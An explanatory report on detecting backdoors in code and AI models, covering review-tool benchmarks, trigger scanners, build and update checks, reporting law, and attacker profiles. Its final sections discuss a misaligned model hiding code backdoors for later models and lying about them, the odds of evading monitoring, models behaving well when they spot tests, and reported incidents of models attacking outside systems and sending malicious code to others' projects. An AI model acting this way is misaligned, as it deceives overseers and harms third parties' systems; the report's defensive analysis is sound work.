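The researchers planted backdoors in 13 open-source programs, including reconstructions of three real attacks, and limited each of Lily's tests to ten minutes. They repeated every test 20 times because fuzzing depends partly on chance. Lily caught the backdoor in 90% of tests on single commits and 83% of tests on whole releases, and it caught every backdoor at least once. It raised false alarms in 0.2% of tests on harmless commits and 4.3% of tests on harmless releases. In the reconstructed attack on the file-transfer program vsFTPd, Lily narrowed 1,407 changed lines to seven.

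Lily can find a backdoor only if the test inputs reach it, and on average they reached about 32% of the lines that a commit could affect. Detection was much worse where a project's test set-up was old. The detection rate for releases of the file-transfer program ProFTPD was 34 out of 80. Most of the planted backdoors ran commands or opened files for the attacker, which is easy to notice once it happens, so the results may not carry over to a bugdoor that only leaves out a check.

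Ordinary security scanners can do much worse. In *Broken by Default*, the scanner CodeQL found none of 90 proven flaws. Those flaws were accidental, but the result is still relevant to planted ones because a bugdoor is a backdoor designed to look like an accidental flaw.

Language models do better than that. In *PRWeaver*, Wang, Cheng and Xie (2026) created 208 attacks on ten real projects, nearly all in Python. They confirmed that each attack worked and that the program still passed its normal tests. They gave the changes to three AI review tools, each run with two models. An attack counted as detected only if the tool identified both what the attacker could do and which pull request was responsible.

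The tools caught between 42% and 79% of attacks contained in a single pull request. Splitting an attack across several pull requests changed the result by no more than five percentage points. In the hardest of the other arrangements tested, detection fell to between 16% and 22%. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best result, and most of the other models were small and cheap, so the strongest models available in December 2026 would probably do better.

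The software around a model also affected how many attacks it caught. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 56% of the single-request attacks in one review tool and 67% in another. Some failures were errors of judgement. In one case the tool correctly described two changes that together weakened a login system, but classified them as deliberate trade-offs between security and convenience and did not flag them. Wang and colleagues did not report how often the tools would flag harmless changes.

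### Backdoors in finished programs

Customers often receive only the finished program, without its source code. The program is harder to check than the source because compiling removes most of the names and structure that help a reader. However, checking the program can reveal a backdoor that an attacker added during the build.

In *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries*, Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could find backdoors in compiled programs. They built a set of tasks, BinaryAudit, from open-source network programs, planted fairly simple backdoors, and gave the agents free tools for analysing compiled code. In most of the detection tasks, an agent had to identify the function that contained the backdoor as well as report that there was one.

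Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?* lists results for 26 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest detection rate, 49%, with false alarms on 17% of clean programs. A version of GPT-5.2 built for coding detected 46% with no false alarms, but the benchmark has only 33 tasks of all kinds, too few to establish that its true false-alarm rate is very low. The newest of the leading models dates from early 2026, and the best detection rate had more than doubled since March 2025, when it was 21%.

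One failure resembled the misjudged login system in the source-code test. The researchers had added seven lines to dnsmasq, a program that assigns network addresses, to make it run any command an attacker sent in a certain kind of message. Claude Opus 4.6 found the right function and detected that it ran commands, but treated this as a normal feature and did not check where the commands came from.

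### False alarms when attacks are rare

Even an accurate check produces mostly false alarms if almost everything it examines is harmless. Suppose that 1 change in 100,000 is malicious, and that a reviewer catches 90% of malicious changes but also raises an alarm on 1% of harmless ones. In 100,000 changes there would be one malicious change and about 1,000 false alarms. Since the reviewer would miss the malicious change one time in ten, there would be about 1,100 false alarms for each true catch. The general formula is:

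false alarms per true catch = (1 − p) × f / (p × d)

Here p is the share of changes that are malicious, d is the share of malicious changes that the check catches, and f is the share of harmless changes that it flags. Nobody knows the real value of p, so the table applies an assumed value of 1 in 100,000 to the measured results.

| Check | Malicious code caught | False alarms on harmless code | False alarms per true catch |
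|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical reviewer | 90% | 1% | About 1,100 |
| Lily, single commits | 90% | 0.2% | About 220 |
| Lily, whole releases | 83% | 4.3% | About 5,200 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, finished programs | 49% | 17% | About 35,000 |
| Hypothetical reviewer with far fewer false alarms | 90% | 0.001% | About 1 |

The last row uses the limit Grabowski and colleagues set for practical malware detection, a false-alarm rate below 0.001%. The models in their test raised false alarms 28% of the time.

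A large company could probably handle the false alarms in the first row. At the rate He and colleagues measured, 44 pull requests per developer a month, 500 developers would produce 100,000 in about four and a half months, with roughly ten false alarms per working day. Checking them at 15 minutes each would take 250 hours over the whole period, less than half of one person's working time. Some would also reveal accidental flaws worth fixing. The bigger problem is that somebody who has dismissed a thousand false alarms in a row will probably dismiss the real one too. An open-source project with two volunteers would not even have time to check them.

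A second check can sharply reduce the number of false alarms per true catch if it makes different mistakes from the first. If two reviewers like the one in the first row worked independently and a change counted as an alarm only when both flagged it, there would be about 12 false alarms per true catch, but they would catch only 81% of malicious changes. In practice, both often misjudge the same code. *MalTotal* (2026), which describes a system for finding malicious projects, reports that the system's false alarms came mainly from legitimate software that behaves like malware, such as tools for controlling a computer remotely.

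MalTotal scanned 120,000 repositories and flagged 1,553, of which 502 turned out to be harmless. Only about a third of the flags were false alarms because nearly 1% of the repositories appear to have been malicious. If the share had been 1 in 100,000, the same system would have raised more than 400 false alarms for every malicious repository. A tool that works well on a public site with this much malware can therefore be much less useful inside a company where backdoors are extremely rare.

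Telling an AI reviewer to be more suspicious may not help. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) tested five models with three styles of instruction and found that they often judged correct code faulty. More detailed instructions could make this worse, and the models sometimes gave persuasive explanations for wrong verdicts.

### Whether AI review can keep pace

The main argument for AI review is capacity. People read code no faster than before, and companies can't train reviewers fast enough to keep up with the changes agents produce, but they can run as many AI reviewers as they are willing to pay for. At the company that doubled its output, AI was reviewing more changes than people were within months. According to *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), only 1% of the developers surveyed had never used AI in reviews. Most used it to understand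 a change (79%) and checked whether its comments were right (89%). Between 13% and 23% let AI write review comments without supervision.

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents can replace human inspection altogether. It concedes that a person who is unsure about a change will usually say so, while a model may silently approve it. Its main remedy is to have several agents, preferably based on different models, agree before anyone merges the change. It also warns that a malicious change could contain a prompt injection aimed at the reviewing agent.

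Current evidence suggests that between a third and two thirds of planted flaws would get through AI review. This estimate assumes that AI reviewers cover 84% of changes, as at that company, and catch 42% to 79% of the attacks they read, as in the tests by Wang and colleagues. These figures come from different settings, so they give only a rough idea of s, the share of flaws that survive the checks.

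A backdoor that a model repeats across many programs is more likely to stay hidden if a review tool misses it every time. Wang and colleagues ran each combination only once, so their results can't show whether the tools would consistently miss the same flaws. Lily's misses were at least partly random, since it caught every backdoor in some of its 20 attempts.

### Whether a reviewer shares the author's blind spots

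Many companies use the same model to write and review code. Friedman, in *AI monocultures*, compares this to proofreading one's own writing, when people tend to see what they meant to say. He points out that financial companies don't let the person who starts a payment also approve it. Like Ghanem, he argues that switching suppliers may not be enough if the new supplier's model learned from the same data. Friedman offers no data, and he runs Qodo, which sells review tools.

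In *Broken by Default*, models recognised most of the proven flaws in their own code when reviewing it, so they apparently had the knowledge to avoid those flaws but did not use it while writing. However, all of the code in that test was vulnerable, so a model that called everything vulnerable would have had a perfect score.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested reviewers on 150 errors planted in 30 texts by Claude Opus 4.6. Ten of the texts were code, and the rest were tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by Claude Opus in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude Opus and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, so some of the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than from combining different models. On code alone, Claude Opus scored highest, even though it had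 written the code.

This is weak evidence in either direction. Song worked alone, did not check by hand whether the software had matched findings to errors correctly, and could not verify some of the records. The planted errors were also deliberate, so they may not resemble the mistakes a model makes without realising it.

The evidence is better for combining AI reviewers from different companies. *MOSAIC-Bench* (2026) found that reviewers from different companies missed different kinds of flaw. The best single reviewer, Gemini 3 Flash, missed 9.5% of the 199 cases, while one reviewer from OpenAI and one from Anthropic together caught them all. With only 199 cases, the pair's true miss rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. The pair rejects a change if either reviewer objects, so a false alarm from either one is enough to block it. Requiring both to object would bring back many of the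 misses.

The objection to having a model review its own code is much stronger when the model is compromised. The reviewers in these studies were ordinary models with no hidden tendency to ignore flaws they detected. A compromised model might approve its own backdoor, because the situation that triggered the flaw would usually still be present during review. A company that uses one model for both jobs would need to test the model itself as well as its code.

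## Checks on models, builds and updates

A compromised model behaves normally until its trigger appears in the input, so testers have to find a trigger they know nothing about. Guessing is impractical because language models often have vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens, which allows over 10^22 five-token phrases. Researchers have therefore looked for signs that an attacker's training leaves inside the model.

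### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner that Microsoft researchers built to work from a model's files alone. It relies on three signs:

- Compromised models memorise the examples that poisoned them, often more exactly than their other training data, and testers can get them to repeat those examples.
- A trigger changes how the model processes a prompt. Models use a mechanism called attention to decide how strongly each token influences the others. In a compromised model, the trigger's tokens attend mainly to one another and the rest of the prompt nearly ignores them. The output also becomes more predictable.
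- Inexact versions of a trigger often work too. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger was enough about half the time, so the scanner doesn't have to recover the whole phrase.

The scan has four steps:

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue the text under 510 different settings. A compromised model often produces pieces of the poisoned examples.
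2. It searches this text for recurring strings, using a technique that biologists apply to DNA.
3. It puts each candidate string in front of a few ordinary prompts, measures the changes in attention and output, and keeps the ten candidates with the strongest signs.
4. It checks whether any of the ten changes the model's behaviour. For code, it runs the security scanner CodeQL on the model's programs and raises an alarm if a candidate at least doubles the share with vulnerabilities.

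The researchers tested 47 compromised models and 13 clean ones, with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They made 45 of the compromised models, following the design of *Sleeper Agents*, and downloaded the other two. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models that answered a trigger with a fixed hostile sentence, and five of the six that answered with insecure code. It flagged none of the clean models. In one of the five insecure-code models it detected, the string it found looked nothing like the real trigger but more than doubled the share of vulnerable programs, which was enough for the scanner to flag the model.

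Six models is a very small sample for the behaviour that matters most here. Detecting five of the six is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from about 36% to almost 100%. Having no false alarms on 13 clean models is consistent with a false-alarm rate as high as about 21%.

The final step detects only vulnerabilities that CodeQL recognises. CodeQL found none of the 90 proven flaws in *Broken by Default*, so a model that writes subtle bugdoors might pass even after the scanner has found its trigger.

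Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and that it needs the model's files. A company can scan an open-weight model before its developers use it, but not one that the owner offers only over the internet. The owner could run the scan, but customers would have to trust the result.

The tests also concentrated on fixed phrases as triggers, but Mada's altered models reacted to any file from the Linux kernel. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) checked the scanner's premise on a model whose trigger was obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt related to the trigger. The check used one setting instead of 510 and left out the scanner's later steps, so it doesn't measure how often the full scanner would fail, but it suggests that a model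 may leak a topic much less readily than a phrase. The study's own method, which compares the suspect model with a second one, made that one text stand out.

Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the tester already knew the bad behaviour, and searched inside the model for the topic triggers that would cause it. Their methods recovered triggers from toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

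An alarm from Microsoft's scanner is therefore much more informative than a clean result. After an alarm, a tester can enter the recovered string and watch the model misbehave. A clean result does not rule out a topic trigger, a subtle flaw or a failure in any of the four steps. An attacker who knew about the scanner could also try to train a model that the scanner would miss.

### Tracing bad code to its training data

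*Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) presents CodeTracer, a tool that works back from a flaw in generated code to look for the training examples that taught the model to write it. A developer reports a bad completion, the code that the model added to a prompt. A language model then summarises the unsafe behaviour, ignoring details such as variable names. CodeTracer searches the fine-tuning data for similar code, keeps the 500 closest files, and uses the language model to check whether each one contains the same unsafe logic.

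The researchers assembled more than a million Python files from GitHub and drew 80,000 clean ones for their standard test. They added 20 poisoned examples, or 140 for one type of attack, and fine-tuned a code-completion model on the mixture. Across eight attacks and three kinds of flaw, CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned examples. It also worked with eight million clean files. Each trace took about 47 seconds and cost $0.33. After the researchers removed the files CodeTracer had identified, the attacks succeeded at most 3% of the time.

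In one test CodeTracer wrongly flagged 40 of the 80,000 clean files, a false-alarm rate that rounds to zero. But only 20 files were poisoned, so about two thirds of the files it flagged were clean. These errors do little harm if the company only deletes the flagged files from its training data, but a flag would be a poor basis for accusing whoever wrote the file. The three flaws are also common in ordinary code, so the false-alarm rate depends heavily on how many clean files contain something similar. Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* raises this concern.

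CodeTracer begins its search only after someone reports a flawed completion, so it can't help when a developer accepts one without recognising the flaw. It also requires the fine-tuning data, which a company that downloaded someone else's model usually doesn't have, and it assumes that the original training was clean. An attacker could file false reports to direct suspicion at harmless code, so Gao and colleagues suggest that a person screen the reports. Even a perfect trace would only stop the retrained model from repeating the flaw, and would not fix programs that already contain it.

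### Provenance records and bills of materials

Other checks cover the route from source code to user. The signed provenance records described in the first section link a package to the repository and the build that produced it. If customers refuse packages without a valid record, they can block an attacker who steals a developer's password, builds a malicious package elsewhere and uploads it under the official name. The public registries npm and PyPI support these records, but publishers can leave them out and many customers never check them. An attacker who controls the official build machine may be able to get a valid record for a tampered package.

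A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components in a program, including the components nested inside others. It speeds up the response to an attack but doesn't block one. When news of the malicious axios versions broke, a company with complete SBOMs could have searched them for the version numbers within minutes instead of having to inspect each product.

*2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with 17 partner organisations, reports that SBOM adoption is growing. The guidance creates no new requirements, but it adds ten data fields to the 2021 version, including a hash for each component, a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. None of the new fields records which AI model wrote a component.

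The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) has published additional minimum elements for AI systems. A buyer could use a list of these elements to learn about the AI inside a product. But the guidance would not cover a router that runs no AI, even if an AI had written all its firmware.

### Reproducible builds

A build is reproducible if anyone who starts with the same source code, tools and settings gets an identical file. Many builds aren't reproducible because they insert the current date or process files in a different order each time. Once developers remove such differences, independent groups can rebuild a release and compare hashes. If an intruder has tampered with one build machine, its output won't match the others. Wheeler's check applies a similar comparison to the compiler.

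Debian, a widely used version of Linux, has made most of its packages reproducible. Reproducible builds are less common in commercial software, where outsiders usually can't rebuild a product because they don't have its source code. A company can still rebuild its own releases on a second system with separate administrators and passwords. In the SolarWinds attack, intruders changed the program during the build, so a clean second system would have produced a different file from the one the company shipped.

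The comparison also depends on starting from the right source. One essential part of the XZ Utils backdoor was only in the packaged releases, not in the public repository. Two groups that rebuilt the program from the same release would have got matching files that both contained the backdoor. Comparing the release with the repository would have revealed the extra part, but someone would still have had to recognise it as suspicious.

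### Pinned dependencies and staged updates

Developers pin a dependency by specifying the exact version their program uses, preferably by its hash. Pinning blocks attacks that replace a package or add a malicious new version. For example, a project that had pinned Trivy's build component by hash would have kept the clean copy when the attackers redirected the version labels.

The npm installer pins components by default, writing a lock file with exact versions and hashes, while Python's standard installer checks hashes only if developers set this up. Many automatic builds still refer to components by label. Pinning doesn't protect against a version that was malicious from the start, and known flaws remain until somebody updates the pinned version.

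Companies can also wait a few days before adopting a new version. A one-week wait would have avoided the malicious axios versions and the package from Anthropic's test, which were all gone within hours, but not SolarWinds' backdoor, which stayed secret for months. Waiting also delays security fixes, so companies need an exception for urgent ones, but a malicious update may look like an urgent fix.

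With a staged update, a company first sends the new version to a small share of devices and continues only if nothing goes wrong. The main app stores offer this, and large software companies use it routinely. Suppose a company sends new firmware to 1% of its million routers, and a fault crashes one router in a thousand. About ten of the first 10,000 routers will crash, which gives the company a chance to stop the update before it reaches the other 990,000.

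A backdoor doesn't cause the crashes that would expose a faulty update early in a staged rollout. The SolarWinds backdoor stayed inactive for up to two weeks after installation, so a one-week first stage would probably have looked normal. Staging limits the damage only if someone happens to find the backdoor before the update reaches everyone.

### The same backdoor in the source code and in the build

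Suppose the router company from the first section uses a compromised model. When a developer asks it to fix the login page, the model adds a hidden second password, and a colleague approves the change. Or suppose the source code is clean, but an intruder on the build machine adds the same password while the machine produces the firmware.

| Check | Password in approved source code | Password added during the build |
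|---|---|---|
| Provenance record | Accurate, and the firmware passes | Misleading if the intruder controls the machine that creates it, and the firmware passes |
| Bill of materials | Correct name and version for the login component | Probably the same, with a hash that may match the altered file |
| Reproducible build | Identical files, all with the password | Files differ |
| Pinned dependencies | No effect, because no dependency changed | No effect |
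| Staged update | Routers work normally, so the update continues | Routers work normally, so the update continues |

Only the rebuild distinguishes the two cases, and it exposes only the intruder. The model's backdoor is part of the approved source code, so every uncompromised build process will reproduce it. In the formula from the first section, build checks can reduce s, the share of flaws that survive, for code added after review but not for flaws that reviewers have already approved.

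The company also has to act on a mismatch. It could sign firmware only if two separate systems had produced identical files. If it released the firmware first and compared the files later, customers might install the backdoor before anyone warned them. Some mismatches would be harmless, and staff who saw those every week might stop investigating.

Both problems would arise if the compromised model had written its password into a shared library that the router company used. The company's pinned version would have the right hash and an accurate provenance record. The SBOM would become useful after somebody discovered the flaw, because every company that used the library could search its own SBOM for the library's name and version.

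### Finding the other copies

A login page that the company's own developers maintain has no such shared name. If a researcher finds the hidden password in one router, the company can repair that router model, but it also needs to know whether the AI wrote something similar elsewhere.

Records of which changes the model wrote would shorten the search. Suppose the company merged 10,000 changes while it was using the compromised model, and the model wrote 3,000 of them. At 15 minutes per change, checking those 3,000 would take 750 hours. Without the records, the company would have to check all 10,000, which would take 2,500 hours. A mark that names only the coding tool helps less, because several tools let developers switch between models.

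Other companies face a harder search because they may not hear about the discovery or may not know that they used the same model. Even for flaws already public, the researchers at Georgia Tech usually couldn't trace the fix, let alone the tool that wrote the flaw.

Defenders could search for the insecure logic itself. CodeTracer's first two stages summarise the unsafe behaviour and look for similar code. These stages might also work on a company's products, but Gao and colleagues tested them only on training data. Owners of finished programs usually lack the source code, so they would depend on each supplier to search.

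### Repairing what has shipped

Once a supplier knows of a backdoor, it has to write and test a fix. If the backdoor looks like an ordinary mistake, the supplier might first fix other reported flaws that seem more urgent.

After the supplier publishes a fix, owners still have to install it. Suppose a backdoor affects a million routers, half of them update automatically within a week, and owners update or replace 5% of those still affected each month. About 270,000 routers would still contain the backdoor a year later.

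A published fix can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to see what changed. CISA (2026) warns that AI may further shorten the time between a patch's release and the exploitation of the flaw it fixes. If a model had put the same backdoor in several companies' products, the first company to publish a fix could show attackers what to look for in the others. Ideally, the companies would release their fixes together, but they can do that only if they know who else has the flaw.

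Fixing a backdoor does not remove an intruder who has already used it, since that person may have stolen passwords or installed other software. The company or its customers also have to look for signs of earlier access.

### Reporting duties in the European Union

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. Its reporting duties took effect on September 11, 2026, and also apply to products sold before that date, according to Mondaq's *Preparing For The EU Cyber Resilience Act*. These duties apply to manufacturers wherever they are based, so a foreign company that sells routers in the EU must comply.

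Manufacturers must report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, and severe incidents that affect a product's security. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from the EU's cybersecurity agency, sets out the deadlines:

- an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the event
- a fuller notification, with an initial assessment, within 72 hours
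- a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available or, for a severe incident, within a month of the 72-hour notification

The reports go through one online platform to national response teams and ENISA. Manufacturers must also inform affected users, as Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers* explains.

The law requires a company to report a backdoor if there is reliable evidence that somebody has used the hidden password without permission. If a researcher finds the password and nobody appears to have used it, the vulnerability alone does not have to be reported. According to Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report*, an attacker's takeover of the update channel counts as a severe incident because it could introduce malicious code into the product.

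The same wording might cover a compromised model that writes malicious code into a product. But the company would first have to recognise the code as malicious. If the flaw looked like a common mistake, the company would probably treat it as an ordinary vulnerability, and the law wouldn't require a report until somebody exploited it.

The CRA Single Reporting Platform doesn't yet accept voluntary reports, although ENISA plans to add them, according to Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026). A company that found an unexploited backdoor would have to warn others another way, even though that is when an early warning could help them most.

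The Act's broader duties begin on December 11, 2027. Manufacturers will then have to design products securely, handle vulnerabilities, provide security updates for a set support period and include an SBOM in each product's technical documentation. Organisations that support open-source projects for commercial use will have lighter duties from the same date. The broader duties will apply to products already on the market only if the manufacturer substantially modifies them. Only the reporting rules will therefore apply to many routers now in people's homes.

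### Federal rules in the United States

US policy has moved away from a common standard for suppliers. After the SolarWinds attack, the Biden administration ordered stronger supply-chain security. From September 2022, federal agencies could use a supplier's software only after obtaining a signed statement that the supplier followed secure development practices. Wiley Rein's *OMB Rescinds Secure Software Development Mandate In Favor Of A Risk-Based Approach* (2026) describes these changes.

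The White House budget office withdrew the requirement on January 23, 2026. In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, the office's director, Vought (2026), called the old process "unproven and burdensome" and told each agency to set rules that match its own risks. Agencies must keep an inventory of their software and hardware, and may still choose to ask suppliers for the signed statement or an SBOM. According to Mondaq's *Software De-Simplified*, the administration had earlier dropped a plan to write the statements into federal procurement rules.

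The statements would have done little to stop a backdoor in approved source code, because an honest supplier could have followed every listed practice and still shipped the backdoor. Their withdrawal matters more for tampering during the build, which secure development practices are better at preventing.

In June 2026 CISA tightened federal patching rules by ordering agencies to rank vulnerabilities by four criteria: whether the system is publicly exposed, whether attackers are known to exploit the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control it gives them. If a flaw meets all four, the agency must fix it within three days and must also check whether somebody has already broken in, according to CyberScoop. That check is particularly relevant to backdoors, which attackers may have used for months before anyone found them. The order can't help while a backdoor is undiscovered,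 because agencies can only rank flaws they know about.

The order's repair deadlines apply from December 7, 2026. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that certifies cloud services for federal use, is introducing matching rules the same day. Cloud providers must assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless they have evidence otherwise. Providers that haven't adopted the rules can continue under a corrective plan until March 7, 2027, after which they lose their certification.

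A separate clause in some federal contracts deals with language models. It took effect on October 19, 2026, and includes duties to report incidents and changes to a model, according to Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026). It applies when the government buys a system built around a language model that will handle government data. It does not cover a company that uses a language model to write router firmware and then sells the routers to the government.

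## Assessments of what different attackers would need

Whether an attacker could get past these checks depends on the access that attacker starts with. A stranger who posts text online and an employee who runs an AI company's training face very different obstacles, even if both want to plant the same flaw in the same router. Both need access to something that shapes the code, the skill to alter it, victims who adopt the resulting code, enough time before anyone notices, and a way to find and use the affected systems.

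The table compares five attackers on these requirements. Its entries are judgements based on the experiments and incidents in earlier sections, since researchers have mostly studied one kind of attacker at a time.

| Attacker | Access | Skill | Adoption by victims | Secrecy over time | Finding and using affected systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider who poisons public data | Easy to publish text, hard to get it into training | Moderate, with no chance to practise on the real model | Automatic if a leading model learns the behaviour | Poisoned text may stay public | Poor |
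| Publisher of an altered open-weight model | Full control of the copy | Low to moderate | The main obstacle | Anyone can inspect the files | Poor |
| Group that hijacks a tool or package | Stolen credentials or a trusted account | Moderate to high | Immediate | Hours to months | Good, because the code can report back |
| Insider or state inside a leading laboratory | Very hard to get | High | Automatic | Must survive later training, tests and colleagues | Fair for an insider, good for a state |
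| Misaligned model | Already has it | High at coding, doubtful at staying hidden | Automatic | Must avoid notice in every attempt | Depends on later models |

### Outsiders who poison data or publish a model

Somebody who poisons public data doesn't know which pages an AI company will collect, which ones its filters will remove, or how the company will train the model afterwards. They can't properly test the attack until the company releases the model, possibly many months later, and if it fails, they learn little about why. The researchers who needed only 250 documents to affect a model trained it themselves, so they knew every document would be used.

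Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, partly describes the filters. Automatic checks cover much, but not all, of the company's training data, and staff also review samples. Anthropic expected to catch most attempts to insert blatantly harmful examples into fine-tuning, and attempts to add large amounts of suspicious text at any stage, but said this was not enough to rule out the risk. The filters may be weakest against the small numbers of documents that worked in the experiments, since a few hundred is a tiny fraction of a leading model's training data. However, a useful code backdoor would probably take more examples than making a model produce gibberish did.

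An outsider who succeeded would still have no list of victims, and much of the affected software would be private.

The publisher of an altered open-weight model, by contrast, can test it as often as they like but needs developers to choose it over the genuine version. In the earlier example, a compromised model used for 30% of 10,000 programs left 18 of them with a backdoor. If developers used it for only one program in a thousand, the expected number would fall to 0.06. Even if the trigger occurred in every program, the attacker could expect only about one program with a backdoor. An altered model is therefore more promising against a particular company whose choice of model the attacker can influence, for example as a contractor who sets up its coding tools.

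### Groups that hijack a tool

Criminals and states that take over an existing tool or package don't have to persuade developers to adopt it, because developers already trust it. They can also choose exactly what the malicious code does and have it report where it is running. They are the only attackers in the table confirmed to have deliberately gotten backdoors into widely used software.

Criminals who steal passwords need to stay hidden for much less time than spies do, as the TeamPCP and SolarWinds attacks showed. A state has the staff to study a particular target after getting in, but few criminal groups would have a reason to spend months learning how a power plant works.

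### Insiders and states with access to a leading laboratory

Someone who can change a leading model's training avoids the biggest difficulties an outsider faces. They can check whether the model learned the hidden behaviour, find out which tests it has to pass, and try again with the next version. If they can also see customer usage records, they may know where the model has been writing code.

Access to a model's training is hard to get and hard to misuse without being caught, because colleagues work on the same systems and an investigation would start with few suspects. A state could recruit or pressure an employee, or break in from outside. AI companies have security controls against the theft of a model's parameters, but these don't necessarily stop an authorised person from altering its training. Senior managers may be the hardest to guard against, because they can grant exceptions to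 the rules.

Anthropic's published ratings provide little information about this attacker. The *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, also from February, excludes threats that centrally involve people deliberately causing harm. Anthropic does acknowledge in it that poisoned data or other deliberate sabotage of training could substantially change a model's behaviour from one version to the next, and that its protections can't rule this out.

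The company's August 2026 risk report separately considers "engineered" misalignment, which somebody causes on purpose. It rates this risk as low because the attack would be difficult to hide and few people would have a motive to cause a catastrophe. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, doubted the second reason because somebody might introduce a flaw for a limited purpose and cause something much worse. A state that wanted a way into a rival's computers, for example, would have a clear motive for the backdoor without wanting a catastrophe.

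### A model acting for itself

The last attacker in the table is an AI model acting without a human behind it. Anthropic (2025) listed "code backdoors to help future misaligned models" among the possible paths to catastrophe in a pilot report, and the same path appears in the company's reports of February, April and August 2026. It is the third of eight paths. In this scenario, described in the first section, a model leaves weaknesses in Anthropic's software for later models to use and gives an innocent explanation if an engineer asks about a suspicious line.

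Anthropic classed this path as needing few harmful actions, but complex ones. The backdoor would have to make the company's systems much easier to break into than accidental flaws already make them. Later models would have to find it much more easily than people could, yet not be capable enough to break in without it, so the plan makes sense only for a fairly narrow range of abilities. Defenders could also ask the later models to search for backdoors, which would defeat the plan unless those models withheld what they found.

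The February report relied on the model's apparent lack of a motive, monitoring of its work, and ordinary network security, and rated each protection as moderately strong. When researchers gave Opus 4.6 tempting opportunities in simulated work on important internal code, it did not take them. Anthropic added that catching even a small share of attempts would probably be enough to prevent a catastrophe.

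That argument is much stronger against many attempts than against one. Suppose monitoring has a 10% chance of catching each attempt. A single attempt would then have a 90% chance of going unnoticed, but if a model made 20 independent attempts, the company would have an 88% chance of catching at least one and starting to look for the others. Anthropic's case therefore depends on the model needing several attempts or being too clumsy to succeed with one.

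The path also covers only Anthropic's own systems. Two other paths concern rival AI developers and governments, but none of the eight is about backdoors in ordinary customers' products. The ratings refer to contributions to a global catastrophe, so a "very low" rating doesn't mean that a bank or a router company faces a very low risk of a backdoor.

### The outside review

METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests AI models, reviewed the February report on Opus 4.6. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, Anthropic gave it an unredacted copy and answered more than two dozen questions. METR agreed with the report that the code-backdoor path added little catastrophic risk, and rated both the reasoning and the information as sufficient.

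METR found significant weaknesses in the reasoning on three other paths, the ones for which Anthropic had treated the model's lack of motive as a strong protection. It thought the tests behind that judgement were not sensitive enough, because a model may recognise an artificial scenario and behave well for that reason. METR probably judged the reasoning on the code-backdoor path more favourably because Anthropic had also relied on monitoring and network security there.

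METR was unsure whether Opus 4.6 could hide harmful goals from Anthropic's tests. Early results suggested that the previous model, Opus 4.5, could sometimes evade monitoring competently when it worked without writing out its reasoning. The main evidence for the limits of Opus 4.6's abilities was a survey of 16 Anthropic employees, all of whom said that it could not soon replace a junior researcher. Five of them had first answered that it probably could or already did, and changed their answers after Anthropic followed up.

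METR also said its confidence was based partly on the public having already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. The lack of incidents is reasonable evidence against reckless behaviour but, like a low rate of reversed changes, very weak evidence against backdoors.

One of METR's smaller objections matters more for human attackers. Anthropic had written that subtly poisoned data would "struggle to compete" with ordinary training data. METR replied that Anthropic had not given its reasoning and that the claim was not obviously true. Clarke and colleagues later found that clean data can strengthen a poison, which supports METR's objection, although the finding comes from small models.

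The review was not fully independent. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though METR said the company's only change was to make the wording of one minor point less revealing.

### Why the rating rose in August

In April, Anthropic called the overall risk very low, but higher than for earlier models. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), on August 14 it raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. The new report covered Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2, both of which Anthropic was using heavily for coding.

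The change does not seem specific to the code-backdoor path. The incidents involved models that attacked outside systems during security tests, and no one found a backdoor in Anthropic's own code. According to a report carried by the brokerage site Webull, the change was partly due to greater uncertainty after the incidents, and Anthropic still considered catastrophic harm from known misbehaviour unlikely. thezvi writes that Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" and chose "low" as a precaution.

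The overall rating could not have stayed at "very low" in any case, because Anthropic rated engineered misalignment alone as "low", and the total can't be lower than one of its parts.

The incidents are still indirect evidence about backdoors, because they tested Anthropic's ability to notice what its models were doing. thezvi observed that Anthropic had missed its models' three break-ins until it reviewed old test runs. In a letter, the office of Rep. Casar of the US House of Representatives complained that Anthropic had not fully explained which models and dates those runs covered, or whether it could now confirm there had been no other incidents. When the August report came out, Anthropic had not yet reviewed the records of the UK test in which Mythos 5 sent malicious code to a stranger's project. That case is the closest known example of a model trying to plant a backdoor on its own initiative.

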